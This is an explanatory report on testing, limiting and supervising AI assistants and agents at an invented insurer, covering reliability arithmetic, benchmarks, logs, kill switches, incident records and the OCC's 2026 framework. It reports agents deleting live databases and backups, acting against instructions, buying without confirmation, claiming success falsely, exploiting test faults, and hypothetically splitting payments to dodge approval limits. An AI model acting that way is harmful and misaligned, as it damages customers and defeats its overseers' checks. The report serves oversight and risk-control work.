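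Choosing claims for review by the assistant's stated confidence is riskier than choosing them by what an error would cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its cases and the other 39.2%. An insurer that knew only the two systems' accuracy could not tell how many reviewers to hire. To find out, it can test each selection rule on claims that experts have already decided and measure what share of the assistant's errors the rule would send to a handler.

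Selective review also leaves some customers without protection. The EDPS warns that reviewers who sample decisions afterwards find harm only once it has happened, and may miss errors that affect groups the sample barely covers. The insurer avoids the worst of this by reviewing every recommended refusal before the letter goes out. When the assistant recommends paying only part of a claim, the customer is easy to overlook because the system records a payment, so the insurer should treat a reduced payment as a refusal of the rest.

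## What more is needed when the system acts by itself?

A firm that lets an AI system act by itself has to test whole sequences of actions, use software to limit what the system can do, and be able to stop it and repair any damage it causes. Suppose the invented insurer turns its assistant into an agent that can pay claims, change customer records and send letters. The agent's errors then reach customers before any employee has seen them.

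The 60 wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims take effect at once, because there is no handler to catch them. The agent also works much faster than people. If some change makes it misread the clause on water damage, it could settle 250 claims wrongly in an afternoon. Thirty handlers would need about a week to settle the same claims, and one of them might ask about the clause during that time.

An early error can also carry through to later steps. Suppose the agent attaches a claim to the customer's old policy. It then deducts the wrong excess (the part of a loss that the customer bears), pays the wrong amount, writes a letter explaining the payment, and adds the payment to her claims history, which raises her premium next year. Every step after the first follows correctly from the one before. The insurer can correct the claims history, but it may never recover an overpayment, and it cannot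 take back the letter.

### Reliability over many steps and many runs

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete a 50-step task without an error only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right.

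The steps in a real task are rarely independent. One misreading can spoil every later step, as with the old policy. But an agent may also detect and correct a mistake, and the insurer can add checks between steps. If software caught half of the agent's errors in time for it to correct them, the success rate per step would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and the rate for the whole task from 61% to 78%.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of a whole task. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). Researchers write pass^k for the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, and pass@k for the chance that it succeeds in at least one. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under simulated working conditions, warns that raising the single-run success rate to the power k gives pass^k only if the runs are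 independent, and that they often are not.

Suppose an insurer tests two agents that each process claims correctly in 90% of runs. The first always handles nine of the ten types of claim correctly and always fails on the tenth. The second fails at random in 10% of its runs. If a tester picks a claim at random and runs it eight times, the first agent has a 90% chance of a perfect record and the second has a 43% chance. The insurer should prefer the first agent, because once testers have found the type of claim it fails on, the insurer can send those claims to staff. It can't do this with the second agent, which may fail on any claim.

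### Why a headline success rate misleads

The best-known estimates of how long a task an AI agent can complete come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. At its 80% horizon, it should succeed four times in five. An operations manager who reads that an agent can do "two hours of work" therefore can't assume that it is ready for two-hour jobs, because the figure may be a 50% horizon, at which the agent is predicted to fail half the time.

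GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and newer models have much longer horizons, but the gap between the two figures matters more to the manager. If he gave the model two-hour jobs, about half would fail, and even an 80% success rate is far too low for paying claims. A logistic (S-shaped) curve drawn through the two points, on a logarithmic scale of task length, reaches 99% success only for tasks of about half a minute. That estimate is too far from the two data points to rely on, but it shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

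The estimates are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's test set contains few tasks that long. All the tasks are software tasks, so the horizons are weak evidence of how well a system would handle insurance claims.

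Averages over real work also hide large differences. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, according to the company's figures for its own researchers' use of agents, reported in the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing code for the systems that run them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The low success rates support him, but the trend is harder to interpret because OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

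Recent benchmarks measure consistency directly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 100 of them about car insurance. Each model attempted each task 20 times, starting from the same records. A simulated customer revealed some facts only when asked. Software then checked the final records and failed the run if any change was wrong, missing or unnecessary.

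| Model | Car insurance, single run | All tasks, single run | All tasks, success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.8% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.9% | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 got about 241 tasks right in all 20 runs, and succeeded in about 36% of runs on the other 266. If it had failed at random across all the tasks, the chance of getting any one task right 20 times in a row would have been only 0.03% (0.665²⁰). The Qwen model solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a supplier could easily make it look excellent in a demonstration.

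A model's success in one business was a poor guide to its success in another. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of runs in retail but 8% in car insurance. The records in this benchmark were invented and the simulated customers were cooperative, so an insurer still has to repeat the test with its own policies and software.

Running a task again does not always help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its data-analysis tasks. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task that they got right all three times, and their failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

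*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of its consistency measures averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half succeed. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Many models also did worse when a request was reworded. The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors, such as wrong expected answers. The insurer should check its own test cases for such errors before attributing failures to the agent.

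### Checking the records and the route

To evaluate an agent, the insurer has to check both the records it leaves and the steps it took. For the £900 claim for a stolen bicycle, with an excess of £100, software can compare the database before and after the run. The agent should have made one payment of £800 to the account the customer had on file and closed the claim, without changing her other records or anyone else's. The letter should also give the right amount.

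The agent's own report cannot replace this check. Li and colleagues found that in about 10% of failed runs, on average across models, the agent had made a change that did not meet the task's requirements, sometimes while reporting success. In about 80%, it had failed to recover from a problem such as an error message or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes carried on as if its action had worked. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with simulated technical faults. These results can both be right, because the 80% also includes failures to deal with business obstacles, such as a condition that the customer does not meet. The insurer should test how the agent handles both technical faults and business obstacles.

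The final records can be correct even when the agent has broken a rule. Suppose the insurer requires the agent to verify a customer's identity before it changes her bank details. If the agent skips the check and the customer happens to be genuine, the records will still look correct. An agent might also split a large payment into several small ones to stay below an approval limit. METR (2026) found this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached some goals by exploiting faults in the tests or using methods the task did not allow. The measured result depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. The insurer should count a goal reached by a forbidden method as a failure, and record it separately from ordinary errors because it needs a different fix.

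Finding such routes requires a complete log. For each action, the insurer needs to know what the agent had read, the exact command it sent, what response it got, and which version of the model and its instructions was running. The payment and record systems should write this log themselves, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

Software can search the log for actions the agent was not permitted to take and for payments made without an earlier identity check. It should also report blocked attempts, because an agent that tries to open another customer's file has a fault even if the attempt fails. An unusual number of actions is another warning sign. The car-insurance tasks in the benchmark by Li and colleagues needed 4.7 actions on average and at most 11, so someone should review a similar claim on which an agent has taken 60. People have to read a random sample of complete sequences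 to check rules that software cannot express, such as a ban on pressing customers to withdraw claims. Their criteria should give extra weight to amounts of money, because Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model they tested on customer service.

### Agents that damaged live systems

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent found a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it wrongly assumed belonged only to the staging copy.

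Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token that was intended for a limited function but gave the agent broad rights at Railway, the company's cloud host. Railway's system carried out the deletion in nine seconds without a confirmation step, and the backups were deleted too because they were on the same volume.

The damage was soon obvious, unlike a wrong answer about flood cover. Some rental companies could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The newest backup PocketOS could at first use was three months old, so its staff began to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who blamed Railway's safeguards more than the model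 and had reason to play down his own company's part. The press also quoted a confession the agent wrote, but this is no better evidence of the cause than any other explanation a model gives of its own behaviour.

There have been similar cases. Rabanser and colleagues mention that in 2025 an AI assistant made by Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it in July 2026. This time the agent reported the error itself, but the backups restored only part of the data.

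Press reports of dramatic cases don't show how often agents cause damage, and small errors in customer records rarely make the news. The reports are better evidence about causes. None of these deletions required an attacker. At PocketOS and in the July case, the agent confused live and test systems and had enough access for that mistake to cause a loss.

### Limits that do not depend on the agent

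Instructions did not prevent the deletion in the Replit case, and Techzine concludes from the PocketOS case that rules written into prompts are not enforceable controls. The insurer should still write such rules, because the agent usually follows them, but it also needs limits in the payment and record systems that apply regardless of what the model produces.

The first of these is least permission, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that settles bicycle claims must read the policy and the claim file and create a payment, but it does not need to delete records, change policy terms or open other customers' medical files. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can do through prompt injection.

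Spending and volume limits restrict the loss from a fault that nobody has noticed yet. The insurer receives about 45 claims per working day. If its payment software accepts at most 60 payments a day from the agent, none above £1,000, the agent can pay out at most £60,000 a day. The software should apply the £1,000 limit to the total for each claim, so that the agent cannot exceed it by splitting a payment. A storm would bring in more valid claims than the daily limit allows, and a manager would have to raise it.

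A person should approve steps that the insurer cannot easily reverse, such as large payments, refusals and deletions. With 200 refusals a month, handlers would review about nine per working day, which leaves time to read the files. If the insurer asked for approval of every step, handlers would soon approve without looking. The approval screen should take the amount and the recipient from the payment system, because the agent's summary may be wrong. The insurer can also make some steps reversible by delaying them. If it holds each payment for 24 hours, it can cancel a faulty batch the next morning, but honest customers wait a day longer for their money.

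Test and live systems need separate data and credentials, so that an agent working on the test copy cannot access the live one. Backups should be stored where the agent's account cannot reach them.

The agent also needs its own account. If it uses a handler's login, the log will show the agent's payments as hers, and the insurer cannot block the agent without locking her out. If there are several agents, each should have a separate account so that an investigator can tell which one acted.

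### Stopping an agent and reversing its work

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable, because the message is one more piece of text for the model to process. A dependable stop blocks the agent's account in the payment and record systems and ends any programs it has started. Software can also do this automatically, for example when several payments in a row fail. Engineers call this a circuit breaker. The insurer should practise the stop during working hours and measure the time from the decision to the agent's last action. If an agent makes a payment every ten seconds and staff need five minutes to block it, it can make 30 more payments.

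Stopping the agent leaves work half done. Suppose the insurer blocks it while it has 12 claims open. For five, it has only read the file, so a handler can start again. For four, it has changed records but paid nothing. For the other three, it has sent the payments but not yet marked the claims as paid, so a handler who finds them open the next morning may pay them again.

To prevent this, the payment software can refuse a second payment with the same claim reference unless a person authorises it. This also prevents a duplicate payment when the first one goes through but the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. Databases can also group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, which avoids half-changed records. This does not cover a bank transfer or a letter, which the insurer can only correct with a further step, such as requesting repayment or apologising.

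The insurer therefore needs a list, outside the model, of the steps completed on each claim. After a stop, staff freeze the open claims, compare the list with the payment records, and decide whether to finish or reverse each one. They also have to look for work the agent had already handed over, such as letters waiting in a queue. Restarting the agent without this check could repeat completed steps. In some cases, stopping immediately is harmful. For example, if the agent is moving records between two systems, it may be safer to let it finish the current record and accept no more.

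Staff also need practice in reversing the agent's actions. They can have the agent settle 50 test claims wrongly, then check whether the log contains enough to restore every record. They should also restore a complete backup on a separate machine, since PocketOS discovered how old its usable backup was only after the deletion.

### What US bank examiners asked in 2026

Bank examiners in the United States asked about many of the same safeguards. In June, CNA reported that they wanted to know whether AI tools could reach or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether banks had "kill switches" to shut systems down, and who had the authority to intervene. By October their questions were more specific to agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit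 Insurance Corporation were asking what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can trace and audit agents' decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down.

Both reports rely on unnamed sources, who said that the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. The framework published afterwards makes these accounts more credible. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives examiners a way to assess banks' use of AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". Under the framework, risk depends more on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy than on its sophistication. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026),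 a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, includes the OCC's example that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), Tier 4 covers uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The insurer's assistant would move towards Tier 1 once it began to pay claims, even if its model stayed the same.

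The controls Greenberg Traurig lists for agents include least permission, limits on the rate of actions, circuit breakers, kill switches, tested fallback procedures and ways to compensate customers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may write down before deployment what an agent is for, what it may do, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The OCC offers these last two measures as suggestions for examiners to consider. It created no new requirements and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

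Khaleej Times reported that European supervisors also wanted euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

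## How do the results enter risk limits, incident reports and supervision?

A firm has to decide in advance which results require someone to act, and what that person must do. It also needs procedures for reporting AI errors that caused no technical fault, compensating the customers they affected, and recording the losses. Supervisors have begun to ask about all of this, though few set their own limits.

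### Limits for the insurer

The insurer and the limits in this table are invented. When an indicator crosses its warning limit, the owner has to find the cause and report it to the risk department. When an indicator crosses its stop limit, the owner takes the affected function out of use until somebody has repaired it.

| Indicator | Warning limit | Stop limit | Owner | Evidence needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
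| Corrected fault rate of answers | 5% | 8% | Head of customer service | Four weeks of graded answers for a warning, one week for a stop |
| Reviewer catch rate | Below 55% | Below 48% | Head of claims | The last 100 planted errors |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 3%, or any leak of another customer's data | Head of security | 300 attempts on a copy, with each success repeated |
| Out-of-scope actions | One blocked attempt | One completed action | Manager of the assistant | An entry in the payment or records system's log |
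| Days to detection | 7 | 30 | Head of risk | The dates when the fault began and when somebody noticed it |

The fault rate is normally 4%. Each week the insurer estimates it from 600 human grades combined with its model judge's verdicts. If one week's estimate is 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 6.5%, so it may not have changed. If the estimate is 8%, the true rate is almost certainly above 6%, so one week of data is enough to justify a stop. Four weeks of data narrow the range around a 5% estimate to about 4.3–5.7%, which excludes the normal rate.

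Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes about twelve times as many graded answers as detecting one from 4% to 8%, mainly because halving the rise to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed. Even with four weeks of data, an assistant with a true fault rate of exactly 5% would measure below the limit about half the time. The insurer can accept slow detection of a small rise. The judge's daily count gives an earlier signal of a large rise, because the share of answers it flags would go from the usual 8% to about 11% if the fault rate reached 8%. Graders could then read a fresh sample the next day.

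The overall limits don't suit every type of question. Answers about whether a policy covers a particular loss are faulty 10% of the time in a normal week, which is above the stop limit, so they need their own limits. If a storm brings in more of these questions and triggers a warning, going back to an older version of the model will not help, because no type of answer has become worse.

The stop limit for reviewers is the point below which the assistant and its reviewers do worse than staff working alone. Planted errors reveal a decline slowly. If handlers normally catch 60% of planted errors and that rate suddenly halves, an insurer planting ten a month would need two months to see the average catch rate over the last 100 fall below 55%, and five months to see it fall below 48%. After a warning, the insurer should have experts re-decide some reviewed claims blind instead of waiting for more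 planted errors.

Proving that the assistant acted out of scope doesn't require statistics. If it opens a file it has no permission to open, a single log entry is enough to prove it. Similarly, under the OCC's framework for examiners, activity outside a system's approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable", according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

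Days to detection is the easiest indicator to misread, because only faults that somebody finds have a detection date. A firm with poor monitoring might find one obvious fault in two days, miss everything else, and report an excellent average. The risk department can test the monitoring by slipping a batch of answers with the same known fault into the graders' queue and timing how long someone takes to report the pattern.

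A stop limit also needs a workable alternative to the system. If staff need four minutes per request, replacing the whole assistant would take about 670 hours of work a day, or 95 people. Answering only the questions about whether a policy covers a particular loss, which are a tenth of the total, would take nine or ten people. The insurer should plan for switching off only parts of the assistant, because managers will hesitate to enforce a limit that would close the whole service.

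### An incident when nothing broke

An ordinary incident form records which system failed and for how long. If an AI system gives a wrong answer about flood cover without going down, both fields stay empty. Greenberg Traurig advises banks to plan for incorrect operation as well as outages, and an incident routine for AI has to cover both.

The insurer could define an AI incident as an event in which the assistant's output or action was wrong, manipulated or outside its permitted scope, and harmed someone or could have done so. It should open an incident only when one customer could suffer a serious loss, when several faults seem to have the same cause, when an attack or out-of-scope action succeeds, or when an indicator crosses a stop limit. Most other faults should only count towards the fault rate, because reporting every faulty answer would produce 400 incident reports a day, too many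 for anyone to read.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. When a handler reverses a wrongful refusal before the letter goes out, the customer notices nothing and the insurer loses only a few minutes. Handlers catch 60% of the 60 wrong recommendations made each month, so the insurer has 36 near misses a month and can learn a lot from them.

Suppose 12 of the 36 errors that handlers caught concern the same clause on accidental damage. If handlers catch 60% of errors on that clause too, the assistant probably made about 20, so about 8 wrong decisions reached customers. The insurer should reopen recent decisions under that clause, even though nobody has complained. If a report takes ten minutes or counts against their department, handlers will correct mistakes without recording why, and the insurer would lose this information.

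### Air Canada and Deloitte

Two public cases show how such events appear in a loss record. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

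Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), it held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

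The assistant gave the misleading answer in November 2022, but an employee acknowledged it only in February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot. A customer discovered the error, and there was no outage. The payment was tiny, so a manager who ranked incidents by cost would put this one near the bottom. But the decision concerned only one customer, and the size of the incident depends on how many others received the same answer. Most of them would have had little reason to go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but an insurer that planned to blame its assistant for a wrong answer should expect a similar response.

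In the other case, the Australian government had agreed to pay Deloitte's Australian firm about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind penalties for jobseekers. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed in October 2025 to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

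Deloitte's operational loss is the refund plus the cost of the corrections. Any contracts it lost through the embarrassment do not count, because the standard definition of operational risk excludes reputational risk. Deloitte would have found the invented works if it had looked up every reference before delivering the report. The department could have made the same check before accepting it, and so could any firm that buys advice without knowing how much of it a language model wrote.

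### Finding the customers and putting things right

Suppose that on 3 March somebody loads the wrong document, and the insurer's assistant starts telling customers that their policies exclude burst pipes. A grader notices on 17 March. About 100 customers a day ask about burst pipes, so by then the assistant has had about 1,400 of these conversations and given the wrong answer in 60% of them, or about 840.

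The insurer must first find out when the fault began. If it has kept each version of the assistant's instructions and documents, it can test the same question on each version to find the one that introduced the error. It then searches its log by topic, because the assistant words its answers differently each time and searching for one wrong sentence would miss most of the others. A model judge can sort the 1,400 conversations, but it will mark some wrong answers as correct.

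In this case the insurer does not need to identify exactly which customers were misinformed, because a letter to someone who received the right answer does little harm. It can write to all 1,400 customers, explain what the policy covers, invite anyone who has had a burst pipe to claim, and extend the deadline. If 2% of the misinformed customers had a burst pipe, about 17 people have lost a claim, and the insurer can't find them in its claims records because they never filed. It has no address for customers who had not logged in, so for them it can only publish a correction.

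Steptoe suggests that banks consider whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct a system's erroneous actions. Both depend on what records the firm has kept. If the insurer deletes conversations after 30 days to protect privacy, it can do this for a two-week fault but not for one that lasted three months. As a compromise, it could keep the customer's reference, the topic and the assistant's version for longer than the text of the conversation.

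### What goes into the loss record

The operational loss from an error is the additional cost it causes the insurer. If the 17 customers have valid claims of £3,000 each, the insurer owed them that £51,000 anyway. The loss record should leave out that amount and include costs such as compensation for the delay and the staff time spent on the letters. If the assistant had wrongly promised cover and the insurer honoured the promise, the whole payment would be an operational loss.

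This distinction matters when the insurer forecasts its losses. If handlers catch 60% of the assistant's errors, the rest cost £59,000 per 1,000 claims. At 1,000 claims a month, the expected yearly loss is £708,000 (12 × £59,000), including the harm to customers. If a wrongful refusal costs the insurer only £300 in complaint handling, its own share is £16,500 per 1,000 claims (25 × £300 + 18 × £500), or £198,000 a year, and customers bear the other £510,000. A complete record of the insurer's own losses would therefore cover only 28% of the damage, and the actual record will cover less because the insurer discovers only some of its errors. The insurer should report both yearly figures to its board.

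Each incident record needs a few facts that older records lack, including whether AI was involved, which provider and version were used, and whether the event shares a cause with others. Under the Basel rules, banks must group losses from a common cause and may ignore events below €20,000 when they calculate capital. A single £2,000 wrongful refusal is far below that threshold, but hundreds caused by one misread clause would together exceed it. If a firm recorded each refusal separately, its records would not show that they amount to one large loss.

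A firm's own insurance also may not pay. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. The percentage is probably so high because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, but the gaps matter however many lawsuits there are.

### Why one repeated fault needs its own scenario

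If errors were independent, the yearly loss would nearly always be between about £640,000 and £780,000, and the insurer could budget for it. A fault that recurs in every similar case makes the loss harder to predict.

Suppose an update makes the assistant recommend refusing all 250 water-damage claims received each month, of which 205 are valid. The assistant quotes a real clause and gives a convincing but wrong reading of it, so the handlers accept its recommendations. At £2,000 each, the wrongful refusals cost £410,000 a month. Two months would cost more than a normal year's errors, and three months would cost £1.23 million and affect 615 customers.

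If the insurer estimates a 5% yearly chance of such a fault, the fault adds only £61,500 to the expected yearly loss, an increase of less than 9%. A manager who looked only at expected losses would hardly notice it, so the insurer should also work through the event as a scenario, asking whether it could pay £1.23 million, who would notice the fault, and how quickly staff could reopen 615 claims. Each week of delay costs about £95,000, and the insurer can use this figure to decide how much to spend on faster detection.

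The scenario should also assume that the usual safeguards fail together. A model judge with the same blind spot would approve the misreading, and a backup assistant from the same provider might make the same mistake. The 5% is a guess, because no firm has enough years of data to estimate how often such faults occur. The size of the loss is easier to estimate than its probability, and a board can act on that estimate.

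### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 (Bulletin 2026-54) as the first from a US federal bank regulator to deal specifically with AI. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, so the insurer is not covered but can still use its questions.

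The framework uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changed the name but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. That range includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so it includes ordinary credit-scoring systems. But the OCC says its framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the model risk guidance of April 2026 covers the rest.

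The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. The last column shows what the invented insurer could give an examiner on request.

| Pillar | Components | Evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A list of what the assistant may and may not do |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The agreed costs of wrongful refusals and payments |
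| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Records of handlers' reviews, and the assistant's permissions |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | The indicators with their limits and owners |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Results of practice stops and restored backups |
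| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Reports of adversarial tests, planted errors and blind re-decisions |

Steptoe lists seven factors that determine which of the framework's four illustrative tiers a use of AI falls into: the consequences of the decision, whether the firm can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and the system's provenance. Crowell & Moring summarise the tiers as follows (slightly shortened):

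| Tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Payment agent; real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; people monitor it and can intervene | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of documents for internal credit memos |
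| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no customer or financial data | General questions from employees; internal productivity tools |

A handler must approve every decision the insurer's claims assistant recommends, which suggests Tier 3, but the files contain medical and bank details and the recommendations strongly influence what handlers do, so Tier 2 is the safer choice. If handlers approved recommendations without reading them, their approval would be what the OCC calls "a nominal click", and the insurer could not use it to justify a lower tier. The reviewer catch rate is therefore evidence about the right tier as well as about the claims department's performance. The same product can also belong in different tiers depending on its use. The OCC puts general coding help in Tier 4 but coding help that changes internal code or access to data in Tier 2.

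The framework is guidance, and Mayer Brown point out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC expects to revise it regularly and discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a person reviewed and approved the content. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners of small community banks should adapt their work to each bank's size and complexity.

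A bank can still face supervisory criticism or legal liability over a weakness that the framework describes. Examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. Crowell & Moring explain that, under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can do so only if the bank has actually broken a banking-related law or followed an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough. But if a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the bank may have broken consumer law, whatever the framework requires. National Law Review reports that the OCC names invented statements about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies as possible sources of liability.

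The framework leaves banks to set their own limits. Greenberg Traurig note that it contains no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to each tier. Morrison Foerster say that, under its monitoring advice, thresholds and escalation depend on a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. An examiner can ask why a bank chose a fault rate of 8% as its stop limit, but the framework gives no better figure. Rules on suppliers are also unsettled. The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November.

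### Should AI be a separate risk category?

Large firms sort their risks into a taxonomy, a list of categories such as fraud, legal risk and system failure. Each category has an owner and often a risk appetite, which is a stated limit on how much of that risk the firm will accept. Firms disagree about whether AI belongs on that list. AI entered the 2026 edition of *Risk.net*'s annual industry poll, *Top 10 op risks*, in fifth place, but respondents were split over whether to treat it as a risk of its own or as a driver of other risks.

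The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it, though Morrison Foerster lists a board-approved appetite among the things a bank may choose to have. The OCC reasons that AI introduces, amplifies or modifies risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. The National Law Review connects this with the agency's technology-neutral approach, under which it looks at what an application can do and avoids restricting it merely for being new. Bhattacharya (2026), who heads resilience frameworks at Santander's investment bank, makes a similar argument in *AI as a Meta-Risk*, where he treats AI mainly as an amplifier of existing threats.

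There is also a practical argument for treating wrongful refusals as a claims problem. The head of claims knows how to recognise and correct them, but might stop looking for them if the insurer moved them into an AI category under a technology manager.

Supporters of a separate category reply that AI risks do not fit the existing ones. Deloitte found that most banks are adding AI risks to their existing taxonomies, but it also says that invented answers and prompt injection do not fall naturally into any top-level category used by ORX, an association of financial firms that share loss data. A wrong answer from a working chatbot does not fit easily under "system failure". Deloitte sells advice on such matters, but the burst-pipe incident is hard to classify in the same way.

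Old categories can also hide a growing risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of the top credit rating, AAA, which before 2008 covered both company bonds and complex bundles of mortgage debt. The shared category was convenient, but it hid how much risk was building up. The example comes from credit markets, so it supports the general point about categories more than any particular answer for AI.

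JP Morgan's latest annual report to US regulators lists AI as a standalone risk factor for the first time, according to WatersTechnology's *AI won't stay in its risk category*. This is limited evidence that the bank manages AI as a separate risk, because a risk factor is a warning to investors and need not match the categories a bank uses internally. The boundaries between older categories are also unsettled. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, was asked in May whether operational risk had become its biggest threat, and he said it had if cyber risk counts as operational.

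The case for a separate category is strongest when several departments use the same model. A single fault could cause wrongful refusals in claims, false statements in customer service and a data leak in security, and each department would record its own losses without seeing the common cause. The OCC's framework is weak on this point because it expressly does not require a bank to add up its AI risk across departments, but a firm that depends on one provider should do so anyway.

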